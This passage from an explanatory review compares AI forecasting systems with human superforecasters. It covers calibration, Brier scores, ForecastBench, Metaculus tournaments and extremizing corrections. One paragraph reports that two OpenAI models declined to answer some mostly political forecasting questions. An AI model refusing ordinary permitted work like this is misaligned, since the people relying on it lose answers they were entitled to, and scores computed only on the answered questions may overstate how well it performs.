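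Each model read the question and its resolution rules, reasoned in writing, answered "yes" or "no", and gave a number from 0 to 100. The models got 64% to 69% of the questions right. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ECE, 0.120, and GPT-5.2 had the highest, 0.395. The other three had ECEs between 0.28 and 0.30. Claude was also the only model with a better Brier score than the 0.240 that always forecasting the base rate would give. GPT-5.2 scored 0.433, far worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would give.

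GPT-5.2 ran at a high reasoning setting and wrote much more text than the other models, and Nel concluded that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. According to the paper's reliability table, GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of at least 90% on 104 questions. Its confidence on those questions averaged 95.9%, but its accuracy was 33.7%.

### A probable scoring error

Another table in the same paper contradicts that last figure. In that table, GPT-5.2 was wrong on only 27.7% of the questions where its confidence was above 90%, so it was right on about 72%.

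The ambiguity in Nel's prompt, described earlier, probably explains the difference. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions. Taken literally, the prompt required a number below 50 with nearly all of those answers, but GPT-5.2 gave a number of 50 or more with at least 230 of them. These numbers were probably its confidence in the chosen answer, while the scoring program treated them as the probability of "yes".

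The reliability table fits this explanation. Multiplying the "accuracy" in each of GPT-5.2's bins by the number of forecasts in the bin and adding the results gives 121, the number of events that happened, whereas GPT-5.2 answered 196 questions correctly. The column therefore shows how often the answer was "yes", not how often the model was right. The 33.7% means that 35 of the 104 events happened, which does not count against a model that was mostly predicting that they would not.

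All of this is an inference from the published tables, and confirming it would require the individual answers. The tables suggest that the other models have the same problem to varying degrees. Claude's numbers mostly fit the literal instruction, since it answered "yes" 109 times and gave a number of 50 or more 123 times. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "yes" 96 times but gave a number of 50 or more 257 times.

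Subtracting accuracy from average confidence in the chosen answer, a measure Michael and colleagues also used, avoids the problem. Nel appears to have treated any number below 50 as confidence in "no", because the bins reproduce the published figures only on that assumption. A model that is 90% sure of "no" therefore counts as 90% confident whether it writes 10 or 90.

| Model | "Yes" answers | Numbers of 50 or more | Reported ECE | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
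|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

All five models still come out overconfident, by 11 points on average, close to the nine points Michael and colleagues found on questions with known answers. Claude's gap could be due to chance, because accuracy on 300 questions has a margin of error of about five points. The other four gaps are too large to be explained by chance alone.

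The average gap between confidence and accuracy can understate miscalibration, because underconfidence on some questions cancels overconfidence on others. The models were least reliable when their confidence was above 90%, where they were wrong between 15% (DeepSeek) and 32% (Qwen3) of the time. GPT-5.2's average confidence in that range exceeded its accuracy by about 24 percentage points, which is serious overconfidence but far less than the 62 points in the reliability table.

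Nel's other conclusions look weaker too. A rough reconstruction from GPT-5.2's error rates at different confidence levels gives a Brier score of about 0.25, slightly worse than always forecasting the base rate. Qwen3 replaces GPT-5.2 as the most overconfident model, which removes the main example of extended reasoning harming calibration. The evidence for that harm was already weak, because Nel compared models from different companies and ran GPT-5.2 at only one reasoning setting.

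### Other tests without search

Older models did poorly, but the best-known test of them is weak evidence about their calibration. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, tested 13 open models, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They asked the models to state probabilities, but most gave too few usable numbers, so the researchers relied on token probabilities. They also compared the models' confidence with a rescaled version of Metaculus users' forecasts, not with outcomes, as they did in their study of forecast updating.

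Accuracy of about two-thirds on yes-or-no questions is weak evidence of forecasting skill. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, got 67% of its questions right, about the same as the models in KalshiBench, though on a different set of questions. It probably benefited from how often such questions resolve as "no".

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), a larger and more recent test, avoids KalshiBench's ambiguity by asking for a single probability for each question. It gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, and no other information. About half of the questions resolved on or after 30 June 2025. On these, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for the base rate. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024, roughly matched the base rate at 0.210, and the 7-billion-parameter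 version did worse, at 0.234.

These results make GPT-5.2's 0.433 on KalshiBench look even less plausible. The two tests used different questions, but a frontier model from late 2025 should not do far worse than a small open model from the year before.

Li and colleagues also split Claude Opus's Brier score into the parts described earlier. On the later questions, the calibration term was 0.012, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 points between stated probability and observed frequency. For the Canadian intelligence analysts, the term was 0.016 and the typical gap was 12.7 points. The difference in discrimination was larger, at 0.034 for Claude and 0.182 for the analysts. Claude was about as well calibrated as the analysts but much worse at distinguishing events that happened from events that did not. The comparison is loose because the analysts chose their own topics and had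 their organisation's intelligence, while Claude had only the question.

The calibration term doesn't show whether Claude was overconfident or hedging. Li and colleagues suspect hedging. The four Claude models made much more similar errors on the later questions than on earlier ones, whose outcomes could have been in their training data. This would happen if all four stayed near the base rate when they knew little, but models that had learned the same mistaken assumptions would also make similar errors.

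A few of the later outcomes may have been in the training data too. Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data ran until January 2026, well past the June 2025 dividing line. Its score of 0.189 was in the middle of the range for Claude models, so there is little sign that the later data helped.

### Models that can see the market price

Models look much better calibrated when they receive news and market prices. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, built a live benchmark called Prophet Arena, which also takes its questions from Kalshi. An "event" is a broad question, such as which people President Trump will officially meet in 2025, and each possible answer is a separate yes-or-no market. The published results cover 1,367 events and 72,136 markets that resolved before 11 October 2025. About 76% of the events were in sports and 7% in politics.

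A search program running on GPT-4o collects news about each event. Every model then receives the same news, along with the latest prices and trading volumes, and states a probability of "yes" for each market. Yang and colleagues excluded forecasts made in the three hours before an event resolved, when up-to-the-minute information matters more than judgment.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
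| o3 | 0.030 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.041 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.042 | 0.184 |
| Grok 4 | 0.043 | 0.189 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.048 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.060 | 0.219 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 0.067 | 0.197 |
| Market price | 0.069 | 0.187 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.118 | 0.234 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.165 | 0.303 |

Kimi-K2 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.048 on Prophet Arena and 0.298 on KalshiBench. Qwen3-235B had ECEs of 0.118 and 0.297, though KalshiBench tested a version with extra reasoning. Model improvements can't explain the lower errors on Prophet Arena, because its results are older.

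Several differences between the tests could explain the gap. In Prophet Arena, models give only the probability of "yes", so the scorer is unlikely to misread their answers. Prophet Arena also has far more forecasts, so chance inflates its ECEs less.

The mix of questions may matter as well. An event with dozens of possible answers produces many long shots, which are easy to rate at close to zero. Suppose that 80% of a model's forecasts are for long shots and are off by one point, while the other 20% are off by 12 points. Its ECE is

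0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.032

which is about the same as o3's, even though the model is poorly calibrated on every question that anyone would need help with. Yang and colleagues prevent large events from dominating the Brier score by giving each event equal weight, but their formula for ECE counts every market equally. They note that o3 made many forecasts below 10% or above 90% and was almost always right on them.

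The market price is probably the most important difference. In an experiment on 100 events, models that saw only the price did almost as well as models that also saw the news, and models that saw neither did worst. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) finds that models with access to the price converge on it without reliably beating it, and argues that such tests measure how well models copy the price instead of how well they forecast. If that is right, the low ECEs in Prophet Arena mostly reflect the calibration of Kalshi's traders.

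But copying can't be the whole explanation, because 18 of the 23 models and model settings had a lower ECE than the market price. DeepSeek-R1 saw the same prices and still did worse than if it had answered 50% to every question. Prices may have been too extreme, and most models may have moved them toward 50%. Yang and colleagues found that models usually gave lower probabilities than the market to events that happened, which they interpret as caution. But a model that was less well informed than the market would show the same pattern, so testing this explanation also requires the models' forecasts for events that did not happen.

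Prophet Arena's figures are a poor guide to how well calibrated a model would be on a government analyst's question about a coup, because the analyst will often have no liquid market to consult.

### Late-2026 tests that hide the price

Newer benchmarks let models search but don't show them the market price. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. The best model had a Brier score of about 0.20 without search, and the five leading models scored about 0.18 with it. On 54 questions linked to Polymarket, the best three models did slightly better than the market.

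A Brier score of 0.20 limits how much confidence a model can justify. A calibrated forecaster who always gave a probability of either 72% or 28% would earn about that score. If a model earned the same score while always giving 90% or 10%, the outcome it favored would occur only 76% of the time, making it 14 points overconfident. Without search, even the strongest models of mid-2026 had little basis for near-certainty on most of these questions.

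Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, declined to answer some questions, most of them political. Wang and colleagues scored each model only on the questions it answered. If a model refuses the most contentious political questions, its score on the rest may not reflect how it would do on those.

Current models did less well against the market in a live test. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) collected search results for 150 open questions from Kalshi and Polymarket, starting on 14 September 2026. They left out questions with market probabilities below 10% or above 90%, which removes the long shots that may make models look better in Prophet Arena. After the events had resolved, they gave the saved results to four models, all of which were less accurate than the market. The difference from the other benchmark could come from its small number of market questions or from the different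 periods.

Changing the search service moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Accuracy and calibration are separate, but a model can hardly assign the right probability if its search tool misses the decisive article. Any calibration figure for a model with search therefore depends on the search tool as well as the model.

Searching the web after an event can also leak the answer. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the events had resolved, the results practically revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions, even when filtered by publication date. Leakage would make a model look better calibrated than it is, because its near-certain forecasts would mostly be right. Wang and colleagues had a language model check web pages for later information before the forecasting models saw them. The checking model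 withheld 16% of the pages, and a more careful check of 3,087 decisions found only 14 pages that it had wrongly let through.

### How much does the wording of the request matter?

KalshiBench shows the problem that can arise when a prompt doesn't make clear what a number means. Other researchers have avoided this by asking for two numbers. One of the prompts in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) asks for the probability that the question will resolve as true and, on a separate line, the model's confidence in that probability, so the model doesn't have to use the first number to express its confidence.

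The exact wording of a prompt seems to matter much less when its meaning is clear. Yang and colleagues tested five models on 100 events from Prophet Arena, using a shorter version of their prompt, a longer version and one that Grok 4 had rewritten. GPT-5's ECE ranged from 0.016 to 0.028 across the versions. Llama 4 Scout's ECE changed most, ranging from 0.134 to 0.167.

The choice of events affected ECE more than the wording of the prompt did. With the original prompt, Grok 4's ECE was 0.117 on these 100 events and 0.043 on the full set, while GPT-5's was 0.042 and 0.020. Small differences in ECE between models therefore mean little unless the models answered the same questions, and even then a ranking based on 100 events may be wrong.

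*Look It Up* (2025) offers some further evidence that wording matters little. It used two equivalent requests for a confidence score on 100 factual questions, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. Both requests therefore ranked answers in a similar order, but one could still have produced higher confidence overall, since adding ten points to every score would not change the correlation.

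Changing the task made more difference than rewording the prompt. When Yang and colleagues asked the models for a "yes" or "no" ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the probability, Brier scores rose from 0.165–0.196 to 0.231–0.267, and GPT-5's ECE rose from 0.020 to 0.071. This is the weakness of repeated answers described earlier.

Yang and colleagues had more success when they also asked for the probability of "no" and averaged the two answers. If a model gives "yes" 70% and "no" 40%, the second answer implies a 60% chance of "yes", so the average is 65%. Averaging lowered the ECE of four of the five models, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 0.046 to 0.028, but with only 100 events, some of these changes could be due to chance. The researchers take the improvement as support for the view that models lean toward "yes". Friedman's security officials showed a similar bias.

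Extra context in the prompt can also make a model's probabilities less consistent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, in a separate session for each question, for the chance that a stock's next-day return would fall within various ranges. In one especially inconsistent case, a model gave 40.0% to one range, 38.3% to the range next to it, and 81.7% to the two combined, although the first two add up to 78.3%. They measured inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. For GPT-OSS-120B, the model they studied most closely, adding either a news headline about the company or instructions for making the forecast increased this profit considerably. Irrelevant details could increase it about tenfold.

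A model's forecasts can be perfectly consistent and still badly calibrated, but probabilities that contradict each other can't all match how often events happen. If a model gives a prime minister a 20% chance of losing office in the spring, 20% in the summer and 55% in either season, at least one of those numbers is wrong. An analyst who asks only one of the questions will not notice the inconsistency.

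## Have AI systems matched the best human forecasters, and would that make them calibrated?

Most of the tests described so far put questions to single models. Companies and hobbyists have also built forecasting systems that combine one or more language models with search tools, repeated runs and statistical corrections. The best of these systems now score about as well as the best human forecasters. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and from tournaments on Metaculus. Both measure accuracy, which depends only partly on calibration.

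### How ForecastBench works

Earlier papers claimed that AI systems had matched superforecasters, based on tests using events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, casts doubt on those claims, partly because information about the outcome can leak into such tests. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark made up only of questions about future events.

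*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes ForecastBench, which releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "market" questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between June and September 2025. A program writes the other half, the "dataset" questions, from templates and regularly updated data. One of these asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period than its recent average. The two halves count equally toward the overall score.

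One of the two leaderboards, Baseline, is for models working without tools or market forecasts. On the other, Tournament, developers may add anything they like, and entrants also receive the platform's probability for each market question, which is usually about ten days old by the time forecasts are due.

Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so raw Brier scores would favour whoever got easier ones. The institute therefore adjusts for difficulty. For a market question on the Tournament leaderboard, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. A negative result means the forecaster beat the market. For example, if the price is 70%, a forecaster says 80%, and the event happens, the price scores 0.09 and the forecaster 0.04, so the adjusted score is −0.05. Dataset questions have no market price, so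 a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how all the forecasters did.

The published scores use a different scale, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A perfect forecaster scores 100 on this index, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. The post said that the index, like the Brier score, always rewards honest probabilities. After a reader objected, the Forecasting Research Institute conceded that this is not strictly true of the index, though the rankings are unaffected.

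The benchmark's human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The benchmark uses their median forecast. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. Today's systems have answered none of the same questions, so any comparison with the superforecasters depends on the difficulty adjustment.

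### The claim of parity

In autumn 2025 the superforecasters still led, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would catch up in November 2026.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

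The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. This is not evidence of a difference, but it doesn't prove equality, because a test with few questions can easily miss a real gap. The institute cautions that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping margins of error are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

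Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, replied later that month with *Not So Fast*. The company sells superforecasters' work to governments and businesses, so it has a financial interest in the answer. It objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. It also argues that many of the market questions call for little political judgment. Its examples are whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

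These are reasonable objections, and the institute had already conceded part of the first. One feature of the comparison favours the humans, however. As a reader of an earlier post by the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out, the median of a crowd is usually more accurate than its individual members. A system may therefore trail the superforecasters' median and still beat most superforecasters. (Cassi's system combines several models, so it has some of the same advantage.)

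A new round of human forecasts would settle more than further argument about the old one. The institute planned one for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. On 19 November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* still cited ForecastBench as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans.

### How much of the score comes from the market price?

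Good Judgment's other main objection is that systems may be copying the market prices they receive. Bastani and colleagues had found this in GPT-4.5, whose forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. According to slides by the ForecastBench Team (2025), the benchmark at first scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the crowd's forecast, so a model could score well just by agreeing with the crowd.

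In *The Copier Line* (2026), an analyst writing as Dominus compared all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions with the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Two appeared to beat it, Cassi's system by 0.022 on the Brier scale and the superforecasters' median by 0.017. But with 527 tests, a few entries will look significantly better by luck. After a standard correction for this, the 442 still did worse and no entry demonstrably did better.

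The reanalysis tested the entrants against the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price they were shown. Dominus writes that they lost to the price they were shown, but that older price would have been easier to beat. On 3,175 questions where both prices are available, the older one had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077. Some of the 442 entrants may therefore have improved on the price they saw.

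The absence of winners is also weaker evidence than it looks, because no entry could have survived the correction on its own, however good it was. That would have required a p-value below about 0.0001, and Dominus's method could not produce one below 0.0005.

Without the correction, the p-values are 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus considers it fair to use these uncorrected values because others had singled out both Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it scored well on largely the same questions.

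A more revealing comparison comes from the institute's own models, which answered the same questions with and without the price. Dominus gives these figures, to which the table adds the equivalent Brier scores:

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
| ForecastBench's models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| ForecastBench's models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
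| Repeating the price unchanged | 70.9 | 0.085 |

Without the market price, the models did little better than answering 50% every time. With it, they did much better, but still worse than if they had just repeated the price. These were plain models without search tools, so a system like Cassi's would probably do better than they did without the price. How much better is unknown, because outside entrants have not run the same experiment.

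The superforecasters saw market prices too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Access to prices therefore didn't give either side an unfair advantage, but it limits what parity shows about forecasting skill. About half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, which left little for any forecaster to add.

Dominus also found that index scores from different dates can't be compared. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI system scored 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts and their margin over the market had not changed. The score fell because the index includes the average difficulty of all the market questions, and the newer questions were harder.

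*Not So Fast* also describes a *Financial Times* test of an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. The system did about as well as the market but relied heavily on market-based indicators. Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who gave a 100% chance to a rate cut in September 2025 when the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but one correct forecast doesn't show that certainty was justified, and claims of certainty were the least reliable forecasts in IARPA's tournament.

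### Metaculus's professionals against bots

Since 2024, Metaculus has compared AI systems with professional forecasters on the same questions. It chooses the professionals for their record on the site. In the spring 2026 tournament, described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots answered 297 questions and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten bots that scored best on the other questions, then compared their combined forecast with that of the professionals.

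This design avoids several of the problems with ForecastBench. Both sides forecast the same events, and the professionals could read each other's forecasts and discuss them. The bots could not copy the professionals' forecasts because they could not see them. However, the bots made their forecasts in the last 90 minutes of the three days the professionals had for each question, so they may sometimes have seen later news than the professionals did.

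If the event happens, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the event does not happen, the formula uses the probabilities of "no". When the bots give 60% to the correct answer and the professionals give 70%, the score is about −15. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the correct answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 57% where the professionals gave 70%.

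| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the interval in the table is estimated from the reported p-value of 0.935. The professionals were slightly ahead in both 2026 seasons, but neither lead was statistically significant. The spring interval makes it very unlikely that the AI systems trailed by close to 20 points. This is stronger evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench's high p-values, which do not show how large the remaining gap might be.

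A single question can still change the averages a lot, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If the bots give 1% to an event that happens and the professionals give 5%, the bots score −161 on that question. Over 99 questions, this one forecast would lower their average by 1.6 points, more than the spring gap.

In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. This pattern would appear if the bots were more cautious. If professionals give 95% to the likelier outcome and bots give 90%, the professionals gain about 5 points on the bots when it happens and lose 69 when it doesn't. But the bots may also have had better information on a few questions, and the totals aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

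The bots did best on questions that asked for a number, such as the price of petrol. Metaculus reports that they trailed by 2.51 points on the 63 yes-or-no questions, but warns that the samples are small.

The bots that matched the professionals were also a selected team. In summer, the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. On an individual ranking, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot, down from nine in spring. The best of the simple bots run by Metaculus, which gives GPT-5.1 news articles and a short prompt, came 18th of 173 in spring. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that in May 2026 standard models were approaching the accuracy of the Metaculus crowd but were still far behind the professionals. An official who asks an ordinary chatbot about a coup is therefore not using one of the systems that matched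 the professionals.

### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Over four months, hundreds of entrants had forecast events such as the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and the price of oil. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours on it, according to an *Economist* article in the Hindustan Times.

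The Cup is a weaker test than the series against professionals. Metaculus (2026) describes it as the site's most popular tournament for humans, and its entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. It rewards forecasters for staying close to the truth for as long as possible, which suits programs that can check the news day and night. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls results like these "exhibition results" and adds that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. The criticism is somewhat more credible because it comes from a forecaster who works with Preseen, an AI company that finished third in the spring Cup.

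First place in a large field is also poor evidence of calibration, because overconfidence can help a lucky entrant win. Suppose ten unrelated events each have an 80% chance of happening. A forecaster who calls them all certain has a worse expected Brier score than one who says 80% (0.20 instead of 0.16), but has an 11% chance of being right every time and beating everyone who said 80%.

Trading profits have a similar weakness. The *Economist* article reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. This was the sixth-best return in the exchange's history, and any group of traders chosen for their success will include some who were lucky. Even a skilled trader need not be calibrated. If a contract costs 60 cents and the event has a 70% chance of happening, buying it is a good bet whether the trader believes the chance is 70% or 95%.

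### What a good score leaves open

A forecaster can earn a good Brier score through calibration, through discrimination or through some mixture of the two. Kučinskas and colleagues explain a Brier Index of 70.6, the superforecasters' overall score at the time, with a hypothetical forecaster who gives 70.6% to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that doesn't. This forecaster always favours the correct answer, so the probabilities should have been 100% and 0%. Two other forecasters could have the same score:

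| Probabilities stated | How often the favoured outcome happens | Calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70.6% or 29.4% | 100% | underconfident by 29 points | 0.086 |
| 90.5% or 9.5% | 90.5% | calibrated | 0.086 |
| 99% or 1% | 91.2% | overconfident by 8 points | 0.086 |

ForecastBench would rank all three equally. The overconfident forecaster is right slightly more often than the calibrated one, by less than one percentage point, and this is enough to offset its eight points of overconfidence. The overconfidence could matter a great deal to a government. If the government treats this forecaster's 1% risk of war as negligible, it will be surprised about nine times as often as it expects.

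A system can also be well calibrated because it relies on the market price, as the models in Prophet Arena may have done. To measure how much of the calibration comes from the model itself, researchers would need to compare its calibration with and without the price, as Dominus did for accuracy.

An AI system that matches the superforecasters can also still be miscalibrated on topics where they are. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives an example from the summer of 2026, when leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics) by the end of the year. AI then solved one. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty, so this case alone is weak evidence of miscalibration, but the post describes a run of similar underestimates of AI progress.

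A calibration curve, which plots how often events happened against the probabilities stated, would show more directly whether a forecaster is calibrated. The institute's July announcement, Dominus's reanalysis and Metaculus's spring report all compare accuracy, and none of them discusses such a curve. Good Judgment's replies don't include one for superforecasters either. The institute publishes the individual forecasts, which Dominus used to recalculate the scores, so other researchers could draw curves for many ForecastBench entries.

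Calibration curves for the comparisons with humans would be very rough. Metaculus's spring comparison had only 63 yes-or-no questions, so chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.12 across ten bins. The superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions have the same problem.

Splitting the Brier score into its parts is also complicated here. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain that the usual formulas suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, but fit less well when a tournament mixes topics and time horizons, weights questions differently or lets forecasters update their forecasts.

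Some forecasters expected calibration to be the hardest part for AI systems. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who predicted in early 2026 that the last stage of catching up would be "brutally hard" because it would require excellent calibration and "knowing when not to be confident". AI systems have since roughly matched the best human forecasters, but this could be due to better research, better calibration or both. Developers evidently don't rely on the models' raw probabilities, since Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and keep it within a fixed minimum and maximum.

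## Do forecasting systems claim too much certainty or too little?

Most of the tests of single models found overconfidence, but developers of forecasting systems have more often reported hedging, where models stay too close to 50%. Developers need to know which error a system makes before they recalibrate its forecasts, because correcting for hedging makes overconfidence worse.

### The evidence for hedging

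The most detailed case that forecasting systems claim too little certainty comes from *AIA Forecaster* (2025), by Alur, Stadie and colleagues, which describes a system built by the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a model, normally OpenAI's o3, research a question separately, and each gives a probability. A supervisor model looks for disagreements among the ten and runs further searches to resolve them. The supervisor's forecast replaces the average of the ten only if its confidence in the change is high. Finally, a formula moves the result away from 50%.

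On 498 ForecastBench questions dated July 2024, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the superforecasters' median, a difference that chance could easily explain. These questions had already resolved, so the search results could have leaked the answers. Leakage would also exaggerate the benefit of the last step, which moves forecasts away from 50%, because that improves the score when the search results hint at the answer. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results revealed later information, but removing every suspicious case barely changed the score.

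They say models hedge in two ways, often giving something like 60% when an event's true probability is 85%, and 95% when the outcome is certain. Individual examples are hard to judge because nobody can observe an event's true probability. In one of their two examples, o3 forecast whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over the following month. It noted that such indexes had risen in about 61% of past months and lowered its initial forecast from 62% to 60%. The index rose. A forecast this close to the base rate may mean that o3 had little other relevant information.

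The other example is more convincing. The question was whether the Brazilian swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. Because the record had survived for 14 years, o3 calculated a chance of more than 99% that it would last any given week, but it lowered its forecast from 98% to 97%, explicitly to hedge against unlikely events. Some caution was reasonable even here, because the month included the Paris Olympics.

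Alur and colleagues think that hedging probably comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but they don't test this. Leng and colleagues found that reward models favour confident replies, which suggests that RLHF should make models hedge less.

Correcting many forecasts at once gives better evidence of over- or underconfidence than individual examples do. When the researchers moved the ten-run averages away from 50%, the Brier score improved from 0.1140 to 0.1076. This suggests the averages were underconfident, since the same change should have worsened the score if they had already been calibrated.

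### How the correction works

The correction is a form of Platt scaling, which adjusts a probability in four steps. For a forecast of 60%, they are:

1. Convert the probability to odds: 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5.
2. Take the natural logarithm, which gives the log-odds: ln 1.5 = 0.405. (Log-odds are zero at 50% and negative below it.)
3. Multiply by a coefficient a, in this case √3, or about 1.73: 0.405 × 1.73 = 0.70.
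4. Convert back to a probability: e^0.70 is about 2.02, and 2.02 ÷ 3.02 is about 67%.

The same steps turn 85% into about 95%, 15% into about 5%, and o3's 97% for the swimming record into 99.8%. A coefficient above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing, and one below 1 moves them toward 50%. The full version of Platt scaling also adds a constant in the third step, which shifts forecasts all toward "yes" or all toward "no". Mandel and Barnes applied the formula without the constant to the Canadian intelligence analysts' forecasts, with a = 2.2.

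Developers usually fit the coefficient to past forecasts. Alur and colleagues instead took √3 from theoretical work by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden on combining several experts' forecasts, to avoid tuning the correction to their own test questions. The best coefficient for those questions would have been 2.27. When they fitted Platt scaling to a different set of questions, the score fell only to 0.1104, a little over half the improvement they got with √3. A fitted correction may therefore help much less on new questions.

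These coefficients also suggest that the typical hedging is milder than in the example of a 60% forecast for an event with an 85% chance. Correcting 60% to 85% would take a coefficient of about 4.3.

Extremizing improves the expected Brier score only if the actual frequency of events is closer to the new forecast than to the old one, because the expected score rises with the squared gap between forecast and frequency. For extremizing to help, events rated at 60% must happen more than about 63% of the time, and events rated at 85% more than about 90% of the time. Extremizing can therefore worsen the score of a forecaster who is only slightly underconfident.

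The next table applies the √3 correction to three of the earlier hypothetical forecasters. All three sort events into two groups, one in which 70% of events happen and one in which 10% do.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | After correction | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 55% and 25% | 59% and 13% | 0.173 | 0.157 |
| Calibrated | 70% and 10% | 81% and 2% | 0.150 | 0.159 |
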